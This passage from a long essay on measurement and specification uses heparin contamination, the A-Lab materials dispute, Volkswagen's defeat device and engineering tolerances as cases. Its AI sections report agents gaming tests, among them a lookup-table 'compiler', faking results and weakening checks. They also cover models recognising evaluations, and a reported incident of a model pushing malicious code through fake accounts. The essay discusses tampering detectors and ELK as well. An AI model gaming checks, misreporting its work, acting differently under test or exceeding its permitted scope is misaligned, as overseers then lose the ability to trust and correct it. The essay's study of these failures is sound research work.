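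The US Government Accountability Office's report *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010) traces how the contamination came to light. In early January 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to receive reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Investigators first suspected a medical device, but within days they found a possible link to heparin from Baxter, which made about half of the US supply. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January, but recalled the rest of its heparin vials only on 29 February, after the FDA had made sure that another company could prevent a shortage. On 17 March, ten weeks after the first report, the FDA identified the contaminant as OSCS. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) think it likely that millions of US patients received contaminated heparin.

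The death toll from heparin is much less certain than the toll from melamine. FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 246 reports of deaths after heparin treatment from January 2007 to May 2008, of which 149 mention allergic symptoms or low blood pressure, compared with 55 and 3 in all of 2006. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives the often-cited toll of 81 deaths, and Devlin and colleagues put it above 100 for North America alone. The FDA never established such a number. According to GAO, the agency examined 94 death reports and judged three of the deaths "probable or likely" to be linked to heparin, without knowing whether that heparin contained OSCS. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number.

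Some of the increase in reports probably came from publicity. At least 97 of the 246 deaths followed events in 2007, but the FDA had received only eight of the reports by the end of that year. But reported deaths peaked at 50 for January 2008 and fell to five for May, after the recalls. A study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also found that clinics using Baxter heparin reported more reactions. So the contamination very probably killed people, though nobody knows how many.

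The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets the country's drug standards, added two tests for heparin in June 2008. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy records signals from a sample's hydrogen atoms, and laboratories use 16 characteristic peaks to recognise heparin. Capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by how they move in an electric field. Devlin and colleagues report that these methods detect OSCS at levels of 0.5 and 1 per cent. Later revisions replaced electrophoresis with a form of chromatography and the old clotting test with assays more specific to heparin. They also limited the lengths of heparin's chains, and one of these limits prevents manufacturers from blending failed batches with good ones.

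Devlin and colleagues warn that screening aimed at OSCS may miss other contaminants. One laboratory method treats the sample with nitrous acid, which attacks a chemical group that heparin has and OSCS lacks. This method would miss a contaminant that also had the group. Requiring the sample to look like heparin gives broader protection, because even a substance nobody thought to look for may add or distort a peak.

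### New materials that were not new

Somebody was probably cheating for profit in both cases, but an honest producer can also end up with the wrong item. The same problem can therefore arise in science, even though King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts it as an advantage for AI in research that "nature is honest".

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. The targets were crystals that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Software proposed recipes based on the published literature, and robots mixed the powders and heated them. An X-ray instrument then recorded each product's diffraction pattern (the angles and strengths of the scattered rays), and machine-learning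 models analysed the pattern to identify the substances present. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system tried another recipe. An error in the target's favour could therefore produce a wrong answer and also end the search.

The claim depended on the compounds being ones nobody had made before. The instrument measured only scattered X-rays, and different structures can give the same diffraction pattern. The most important gap between the claim and the measurement involved *disorder*. In a calculated crystal, each element has its own set of positions, but in many real crystals two elements share a set at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. An ordered crystal often produces diffraction lines that its disordered counterpart lacks, but the two may be indistinguishable by X-ray diffraction if the elements have similar numbers of electrons.

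Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each of the A-Lab's products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds. In other cases, a mixture of known substances explained the pattern better, or the A-Lab had correctly identified a compound that had already been reported. Leeman and colleagues argued that automated analysis of these patterns was not yet reliable, and that besides looking for evidence of the target, a chemist has to check whether known materials could explain the same pattern.

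In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, re-analysed the other patterns by hand, and found four successes inconclusive. The count of successes is now 36 out of 57. They also state in the corrected paper that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, because the calculations can't represent disorder.

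Much of the dispute arises from two different specifications of the task. If the task was to make something unknown to science, the correction gives up the original claim. If it was to make the target or a partly disordered version of it, the 36 successes may well stand. Szymanski and colleagues say that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, and reviewers checked the re-analysis. That doesn't fully answer Leeman and colleagues, who thought many of the identifications were wrong regardless of whether the materials were new.

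A later experiment shows how much the definition of success matters. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together. They counted a compound as a success only if it formed with the predicted ordered structure and nobody had reported it before. Three met this standard. Also counting disordered versions and already known compounds would have raised the total to as many as 16.

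Di Gianluca and colleagues fitted both ordered and disordered models to their patterns and looked for the lines that only order produces. For a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, for example, the ordered model predicts a line at 23.6 degrees. The measured pattern has no such line, so the molybdenum and iridium had not taken up their separate positions.

They had more trouble checking novelty, for which the instrument is a database search. They had screened out known compounds mainly through the databases, but a more thorough literature search later turned up earlier reports of three compounds they had made. One of these was in the main database of known crystals, although another database labelled it "theoretical".

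### Programs that pass the visible tests

AI systems that write software often work towards a set of automatic tests, but a program can pass every test and still fail in use. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on 30 tasks. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

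An AI agent is given a written specification and a suite of visible tests, which it can run as it works. Each visible test checks a single feature. The researchers hold back a second suite that tests those features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test requires both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both suites.

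Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure by a route its designer did not intend. Three of the programs they describe show how differently such gaps can arise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, lookup table | 97% | 0% |
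| C compiler, genuine attempt | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% |

OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its own "compiler" looks up each input in the table and returns the stored output. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler, but the search procedure around the agent selected for the score on the visible tests and so kept the lookup table.

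Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Failures like the one in the database, which Zhao and colleagues don't regard as deliberate, were much more common. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had brought in. The visible tests passed because each part worked on its own.

"Reward hacking" therefore seems too strong a name for much of the gap, some of which may exist because combining features is harder than writing them. A small gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a program is good. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and the genuine compiler has a gap of only 10 points although it fails most of the held-out tests. The gap is more useful as a measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

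Across about 2,000 runs, nearly all agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those over 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

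Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Stronger models have since replaced the study's main models, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. If the trend has continued, current models would do better on the same tasks. But people also give stronger models larger tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap in everyday work is shrinking.

The obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that could already do the work and lacked only feedback. Hidden tests also have limits, because a finite suite can't cover every use of a program.

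### What lies outside the finished item

Better tests of the item would have caught the substitutes described so far. Some things people want from a product are harder to check by testing the item, including freedom from side effects, an acceptable method of production, and durability.

Side effects depend on where the item ends up as well as on the item itself. Staff at a Brazilian hospital found that OSCS made up about 5 per cent of the mass of heparin they were using, yet none of the patients who received it had allergic reactions or a sudden fall in blood pressure. According to *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs*, this OSCS could not activate prekallikrein. So even a correct measurement of OSCS content isn't enough to tell whether a patient will come to harm. Finding unexpected side effects requires trying the item in conditions like those in which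 it will be used and watching for more than a fixed list of problems. Some side effects, such as the extra superintelligences in Yudkowsky's strawberry example, may leave no trace on the item.

The heparin contamination also began far from the finished drug. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* concludes that someone intentionally introduced the contaminants in the initial steps of production. In China, small workshops process the pig intestines, and consolidators mix the workshops' batches. GAO found that the FDA had inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis. When inspectors went, one consolidator refused to let them walk through its laboratory or see its records. The FDA never determined the original source of the contamination.

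If two methods produce exactly the same item, no test of the item can reveal which one the producer used. A buyer who objects to child labour has to inspect the factory, because the shirt may be identical either way. Software sometimes retains evidence of how it works. Anyone who read the 2,900-line "compiler" would see that it compiles nothing, though few people would read 100,000 lines to find out.

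Durability is hard to test because a material can change after the test. The Brazilian researchers suspected that their OSCS had lost some of its sulfate in transport or storage. Checking directly whether a roof coating lasts twenty years takes twenty years, so manufacturers speed up ageing with heat, assuming that a few weeks in an oven cause the same changes as years on a roof. That assumption may hold for familiar materials but fail for a new one that survives the oven and cracks in sunlight.

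## Tampering with the instrument and recognising the test

A roof coating can pass an oven test and then crack in sunlight without anyone having interfered with the test. A producer with some influence over the inspection can also arrange what reaches the instrument, change the reading, or behave well only during the test.

The reading is again *M*(*w*), where *M* is the instrument and *w* is the item. A producer who arranges the presentation changes neither, but chooses the conditions that *M* depends on, such as the camera angle. Tampering replaces *M* with something else, so the display no longer responds to *w* as the inspector assumes. A producer who recognises the test shows *w* to the inspector and delivers something worse to everyone else, so *M*(*w*) accurately measures an item that no customer gets.

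### Looking right to the camera

Chelsea Finn's robot held a block so that it only looked slotted, but it did nothing to its cameras. An idealised camera reduces a point at (*x*, *y*, *z*), where *z* is the distance in front of the lens, to the two numbers *x*/*z* and *y*/*z*. If the slot is at (20, 10, 100), in centimetres, a block at (10, 5, 50) appears at the same spot in the picture, (0.2, 0.1), although it is half a metre away from the slot. So does every other point on the line from the lens through the slot. The nearer block looks twice as big, but a system trained only on honest demonstrations may not have needed to learn that size matters.

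The angles of the robot's joints determine its hand's position in all three dimensions, including along the camera's line of sight, where the camera barely registers movement. That would explain why adding the angles to the readings helped. The joint sensors would be a poor test on their own, since they would give the same readings if the robot had dropped the block on the way. The commenter who relayed the story on Arbital added that this case has many possible solutions and doesn't illustrate the full difficulty.

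The same thing can happen when the instrument is a person. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which fooled the human observer. Neither machine needed any concept of deception, because training rewarded whatever looked right, and that was easier to achieve than a real grasp.

A user who reads only a coding agent's summary sees the work only as the agent describes it. Rogero cites a study in which the research lab Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

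### Knowing that the sensors were fooled

A child who holds a thermometer against a radiator gets a reading of 39 °C without having a fever. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes anomalies in the measurement from anomalies in the underlying process. The first kind changes only the reading, whereas the second can also change whatever depends on that process. A fever can change the child's pulse, for example, so a parent who doubts the reading can check the pulse as well.

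Checking the consequences works until the producer can fake those as well. Alignment researchers have therefore asked whether the AI system itself could report the tampering. In their standard example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a model has learned to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, a model that predicts the picture correctly probably represents the photograph somewhere in its calculations, even though its output shows only a diamond. Getting a model to report such facts is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

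Asking a model whether the diamond is still there, and training it on people's answers, may not teach it to report what it knows, because people get their answers from the camera. The model could instead learn to report what someone watching the camera would conclude. The two policies give the same answer whenever the camera is right. When the camera shows a diamond that is gone and nobody notices, the training label is "yes", so training penalises the truthful answer. Throwing out every doubtful case doesn't help much, because the two policies score equally on the cases that remain.

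The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that Christiano founded, tried to avoid relying on labels by asking why the readings agree. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the idea in a toy world. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps under fixed rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

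Some scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each reports whether its own cell is alive, and each fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001 per cent of steps. This actually happens on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and they train a model to predict the readings. In ARC's example, the model does this by filling a large grid at random and simulating it.

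ARC then looks for an argument, based on the model's workings, that explains the correlation. Treating every cell as independent explains none of it. A much better explanation is that the starting grid happens to contain a glider on the right diagonal, nothing gets in its way, and it sets off A and then, 100 steps later, B. Without any labelled cases, one can then judge a new case in which both sensors fired by checking whether those events happened in the model's simulation. If they didn't, something else set off the sensors.

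Usually a correlation has several causes. Gliders might account for 99.99 per cent of this one, and the rest might come from acorns, patterns that expand until they reach both sensors. ARC's rule flags a new case if any argument explains at least 99.9 per cent of the correlation in the training data without covering the new case. An argument that covers only gliders meets that threshold, so the rule flags every acorn. For the same reason, the rule should flag a device that tampers with the sensors, provided such devices were rare or absent in training.

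The rule may also flag real gliders. If the training data doesn't include gliders produced by a "glider gun", they would count as anomalies. ARC suggested pointing to the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the passing glider and not the gun that produced it, but was not sure this would work. Every case also has some rare feature. An argument restricted to cases without that feature would still explain almost all the training data but would not cover the new case, so the rule would flag everything. ARC hoped to define arguments in a way that rules out such restrictions.

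If the method succeeds, ARC expects it to distinguish a plan that puts a real strawberry on a plate from an equally complicated plan that substitutes a convincing fake or tampers with the sensors. It would check whether the red colour, the seeds and the flavour all come from their usual common cause. ARC considers Yudkowsky's version, which requires two strawberries identical at the cellular level, harder to define and less interesting.

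### Testing tampering detectors

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for scoring tampering detectors. Each item is a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden true answer.

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Is the diamond still there? |
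| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Is the money there? |
| Text properties | A passage and rules for rewriting it | Whether the new version contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Did the passage meet the condition meant to trigger all three? |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, some tests and a proposed solution | Test results | Is the solution correct? |

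In the trusted part of each dataset, the items are simple and the measurements match the truth. The untrusted part includes fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the true answer is no. The researchers trained language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They tried to turn these models into detectors of fake positives without using the true answer for any untrusted item. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

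One method used failed tampering as a clue. If a thief tampers with the camera but not the scales, the readings conflict. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to separate untrusted items with conflicting measurements from the trusted items. They left all other items out of its training and hoped it would also respond to tampering that had affected every measurement. This method did best on the stories and clearly beat simple baselines on text properties, but on both it fell well short of a classifier trained on the true answers. On the diamonds, four methods beat the baselines, though the paper's text and its summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to the classifier trained on the true answers. No method made much progress on function correctness.

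These results date from a time of much smaller models, and the researchers built the discrepancies into the data in advance, so no model was trying to get past the detector. The function dataset hardly involves tampering. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, so it passes unaltered tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that failed tampering attempts leave no strong evidence in this dataset or the text properties dataset, which makes both less realistic.

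Later work on *mechanistic anomaly detection*, like ARC's, tries to determine whether an output was produced in the normal way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares each new output with a trusted set using influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same network parameters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that such monitoring may not need a deep description of each mechanism, but notes that a leading method for decomposing networks identifies active features rather than active mechanisms. Such a detector also needs a trusted set free of tampering, and for the hardest tasks it may be difficult to find anyone who can confirm that a set meets this condition.

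### A car that recognised the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests with accurate readings from untouched instruments. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust uses fuel and wears the equipment, so a manufacturer gains by doing it only during a test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold cars in the United States with software that monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had run. The software ran the emission controls in full when the pattern matched the official test and cut them back on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. US law calls such a mechanism a *defeat device*.

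In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had engineers at West Virginia University measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable analysers. The group expected to show that American diesels were clean. Depending on the route, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both passed in a Californian laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory ones, but the discrepancy was so large that this hardly mattered. The road tests revealed the excess emissions because Volkswagen's software did not run the emission controls in full outside the laboratory.

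The discrepancy didn't prove fraud, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update that brought only a limited improvement. Californian regulators kept testing. In September 2015, with approval of its new models at stake, the company admitted to the defeat device, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

### Models that suspect a test

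A language model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the two, which would have a similar effect to a defeat device even if no developer wrote one in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem after one of its hacking exercises went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer was a real person, but the model had described its targets as "personas".

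*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Anthropic's newer models did this much less often: Opus 5 in 1 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none.

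Those newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The improvement might therefore come from better training or better recognition of the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't confidently attribute it to training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

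The results may also be biased the other way, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. Models can also be wrong about what is simulated, as Mythos 5 was in the July incident when it stated that real people were simulated.

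Asking a model what it would do and watching it work can give very different results. The researchers replayed the July incident in simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With sixteen edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

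Most of these figures for suspicion come from what a model writes in its chain of thought, the working notes it produces before it acts, so they could miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. The rates also vary greatly between tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. It did so most in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as those about resisting shutdown.

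The equivalent of driving the car on the road is to observe models in real use, or to build tests that a model can't tell from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes AISI's attempt at the second, with test runs that none of the models examined could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Here the model under test is the instrument, and the evaluator is the producer, who has to make a copy that the instrument can't tell from the original. A stronger model may detect differences that these models missed. Test environments can also leak details about the evaluator. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent confined to a sandbox worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

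### How often models cheat, and whether hardening helps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often AI agents exploit the way a task is set up or checked when they could do the work honestly. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the right answers, and a separate set of rules scans the log of the agent's actions. A run can therefore count as both correct and exploitative, for instance if the agent copies the right answers from one of the grader's files. Other agents invented results for an analysis they hadn't run, or interfered with the measurement of their own speed.

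Exploit rates among the 13 models, which date mainly from 2024 and 2025, ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. The rewards are a likely cause of the difference in exploit rates, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

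Thaman then hardened the tasks by protecting the grader's files, checking each step, randomising intermediate results and rejecting malformed answers. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. These precautions are simple, but according to Thaman, public benchmarks rarely include them. The scanning rules catch only known types of exploit, however, so subtler ones may have survived the hardening unnoticed.

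Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from zero to 1.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. In tasks that built on one another, the rate also jumped at the first step whose criteria the agent couldn't check for itself. This is a problem for sequestered tests and for the hidden suites that SpecBench used to expose bad programs, because an agent that can't see the criteria may be more likely to fake the work.

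Newer models still cheat. AISI found in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates in hacking tests, ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to capability. When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Their chain of thought often didn't mention the cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, 28 per cent of the exploits by models with visible reasoning had no stated rationale, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss them.

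METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has found much higher rates on some tasks. In its report on February and March 2026, which Rogero quotes, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the grading in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. In June METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model on its main suite of software tasks. METR did not consider the model's scores a robust measure of its abilities.

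These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. NIST, the US national metrology institute, counts as cheating any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This definition makes sense for measurement, since an unintended shortcut distorts the result even if the model took it innocently. It is less useful for judging whether a model would knowingly defy its user.

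Telling a model not to cheat may achieve little. In a METR experiment from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model exploited its task in 80 per cent of runs, both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95 per cent when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

Blocking a shortcut can also lead an agent to look for another. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their tests. Protecting the grader's own files does not stop an attack on another company that may hold the answers.

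## Setting tolerances and acceptance limits

A test that nobody can tamper with still needs sensible limits. Engineers first decide which properties of the item matter and give each one a tolerance. They then set acceptance limits for the readings, allowing for the instrument's errors.

### Starting from what the item is for

Suppose a steel shaft has to turn in an oiled hole. The shaft seizes if the gap between them is under 0.02 millimetres, because the oil can't form a film, and rattles if the gap is over 0.06. The engineer uses these limits to set the sizes of both parts. With holes between 20.00 and 20.02 millimetres wide and shafts between 19.96 and 19.98, the smallest possible gap is 0.02 and the largest is 0.06, so any shaft works in any hole. Allowing the hole a range of only 0.01 and the shaft 0.03 would also work, and the choice depends on which part is cheaper to make accurately.

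The engineer also sets limits on the shaft's roughness and hardness, because they affect how long it lasts, but not on its colour, which makes no difference.

OIML defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", so an inspector has no basis for rejecting an item over a need that nobody stated. A few limits are set by physics and can go unwritten. For example, a rule that waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre has an implicit lower limit of zero, because a concentration can't be negative. People have to choose the other limits, and OIML treats that choice as a business or policy decision that depends on what happens when an item misses them.

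People can also overlook a danger when they set the limits. Reliability engineers call unanalysed contributions to risk *completeness uncertainty*. OIML notes that this is unrelated to measurement uncertainty, so measuring the listed properties more accurately doesn't make up for one that is missing from the list. A dairy could have doubled the precision of its nitrogen test and still have bought milk containing melamine.

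The same approach works for AI tasks. Suppose a language model summarises medical records for doctors who will prescribe from the summaries. Every current drug and allergy must appear, and every dose must be exact, but the wording can vary freely. A test that counts how many words the summary shares with a reference summary penalises harmless rewording and hardly lowers the score when a dose changes from 5 to 50 milligrams.

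### What the definition leaves open

A one-metre steel rod is about 0.12 millimetres longer at 25 °C than at 15 °C. If a drawing requires the rod's length to be measured but gives no temperature, any value in that range is correct. An instrument accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre could measure any of those lengths, but its accuracy wouldn't help determine which temperature the designer intended.

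JCGM describes definitional uncertainty as the smallest uncertainty anyone can achieve in practice for a given measurand. Reducing it requires changing the measurand's definition, for instance by adding "at 20 °C".

The same limit applies to an AI judge that marks essays out of 100. Suppose careful teachers using the same marking guide differ by a standard deviation of 5 points, because the guide doesn't explain how to weigh style against argument. The judge adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The squares of independent standard deviations add, so the total is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points. Eliminating the judge's own error would only reduce the total to 5.

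A more detailed marking guide could reduce definitional uncertainty further, but the extra detail can change what the judge measures. If the guide defined quality as the number of correctly cited sources, teachers would hardly disagree, but students could get high marks for well-referenced work that makes no sense. A task-setter may therefore have to accept some definitional uncertainty to keep the measurand close to what people want.

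In 2026, JCGM put the fourth edition of the vocabulary that contains these definitions to a vote. Only editorial comments could change the text, and substantive technical comments had to wait for a later edition. In mid-2026, the published version was still ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), marked for revision.

The fourth edition will not settle the argument over how to define measurement uncertainty. The proposed wording describes uncertainty as doubt. Critics object that it would apply only to measurands with a single true value, which would exclude those with definitional uncertainty, such as the rod's length at an unstated temperature. Some members of the vocabulary group also thought the webinar on the proposal had presented the question unevenly, and published their concerns in *Metrologia*.

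### A specification for the strawberries

The strawberry test described earlier required every cell in one fruit to have a counterpart within five micrometres in the other. Definitional uncertainty makes that limit doubtful. A ripe strawberry sags under its own weight, loses water once picked, and deforms when sliced, so the position of a cell is probably not defined to within five micrometres, however good the microscope. Comparing which cells touch each other would be better, because neighbouring cells mostly stay neighbours when the fruit sags. The specification also has to define which cells count, because the vessels that carry water through the fruit consist of dead cells, and bacteria live on its skin.

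The earlier test also allowed no mismatches, so it would fail even a perfect copy. Suppose the software that identifies cell types mislabels one cell in 100 at random. Two identical fruits would then appear to differ in about 2 per cent of their cells, or 200,000 in a fruit with ten million. An inspector who knows the error rate can correct for it. A reading of 2.3 per cent, for example, would mean a true difference of about 0.3 per cent.

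Assume that the task-setter wants evidence of very fine control over living matter and also wants to eat the result. A short specification, with invented figures, could begin with the preparation:

The task-setter supplies one ripe strawberry as the reference. The AI delivers three copies, and the inspector chooses one to slice. The inspector keeps that copy and the reference in the same box at 4 °C for twelve hours, weighs and scans them, and then slices both within the same hour. Plant cells count, including the dead cells of the vessels, but microbes do not.

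It would then list the properties and their limits:

| Property | Method | Permitted difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Laboratory scales | 0.1 g |
| Outer shape | Surface scan, fruit resting in a standard cradle | 0.5 mm at any point |
| Number of cells of each type | Microscope images of stained slices | 0.5 per cent |
| Cells with different neighbours | The same images, corrected for labelling errors | 1 per cent of cells |
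| Water, sugars and acids | Chemical analysis of unstained slices | 2 per cent of each |
| Substances not found in the reference | Chemical analysis of unstained slices | 10 micrograms per kilogram of each |

The last row covers poisons without naming them, but only those that the chemical analysis can detect. The table still leaves a lot unspecified. For example, the copy's cells could carry altered genes, since the original task requires a match only down to the cellular level.

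A long list of properties also makes the verdict less certain. If the inspector is 95 per cent sure of each of the six properties, and the doubts are independent, they are only about 74 per cent sure that the copy meets all of them. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole list, the inspector would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each property.

### Go and no-go gauges

Factories often check tolerances without taking numerical readings. For a hole that must be between 20.00 and 20.02 millimetres wide, an inspector can use two gauges. The *go gauge* is 20.00 millimetres wide and must fit into the hole. The *no-go gauge* is 20.02 millimetres wide and must not fit.

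The two gauges need different shapes because they check different things, as the British instrument maker William Taylor explained in 1905. Under *Taylor's principle*, the go gauge checks the whole form at once, so for a round hole it is a full cylinder as long as the hole. The no-go gauge checks one dimension at a time, so it can be a thin rod that touches the walls at only two points, and the inspector tries it in several directions.

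A go gauge has to be as long as the hole it checks, because a short one can miss a bend. A hole might be 20.01 millimetres wide at every depth but bend by 0.05 millimetres along its length. A short plug would follow the bend and the hole would pass inspection, but a straight shaft 19.98 millimetres wide would jam. A full-length go gauge would also jam, so the inspector would reject the hole.

An oval hole shows why the no-go gauge has to be narrow. Suppose the hole measures 20.01 millimetres in one direction and 20.05 in the other. A full cylinder of 20.02 millimetres is too wide for the narrow direction, so it doesn't fit and the inspector wrongly passes the hole. A thin rod of the same length fits across the wide direction and reveals the fault. More generally, one bad dimension is enough to spoil a part, but a no-go gauge that checked all the dimensions at once would catch only parts that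 were bad in every one.

Both halves of the principle apply to test suites. Tests of a program's intended behaviour should combine features the way users will. SpecBench's visible tests checked one feature at a time, like a short plug, and the database program that passed all of them failed 65 per cent of the tests that combined features.

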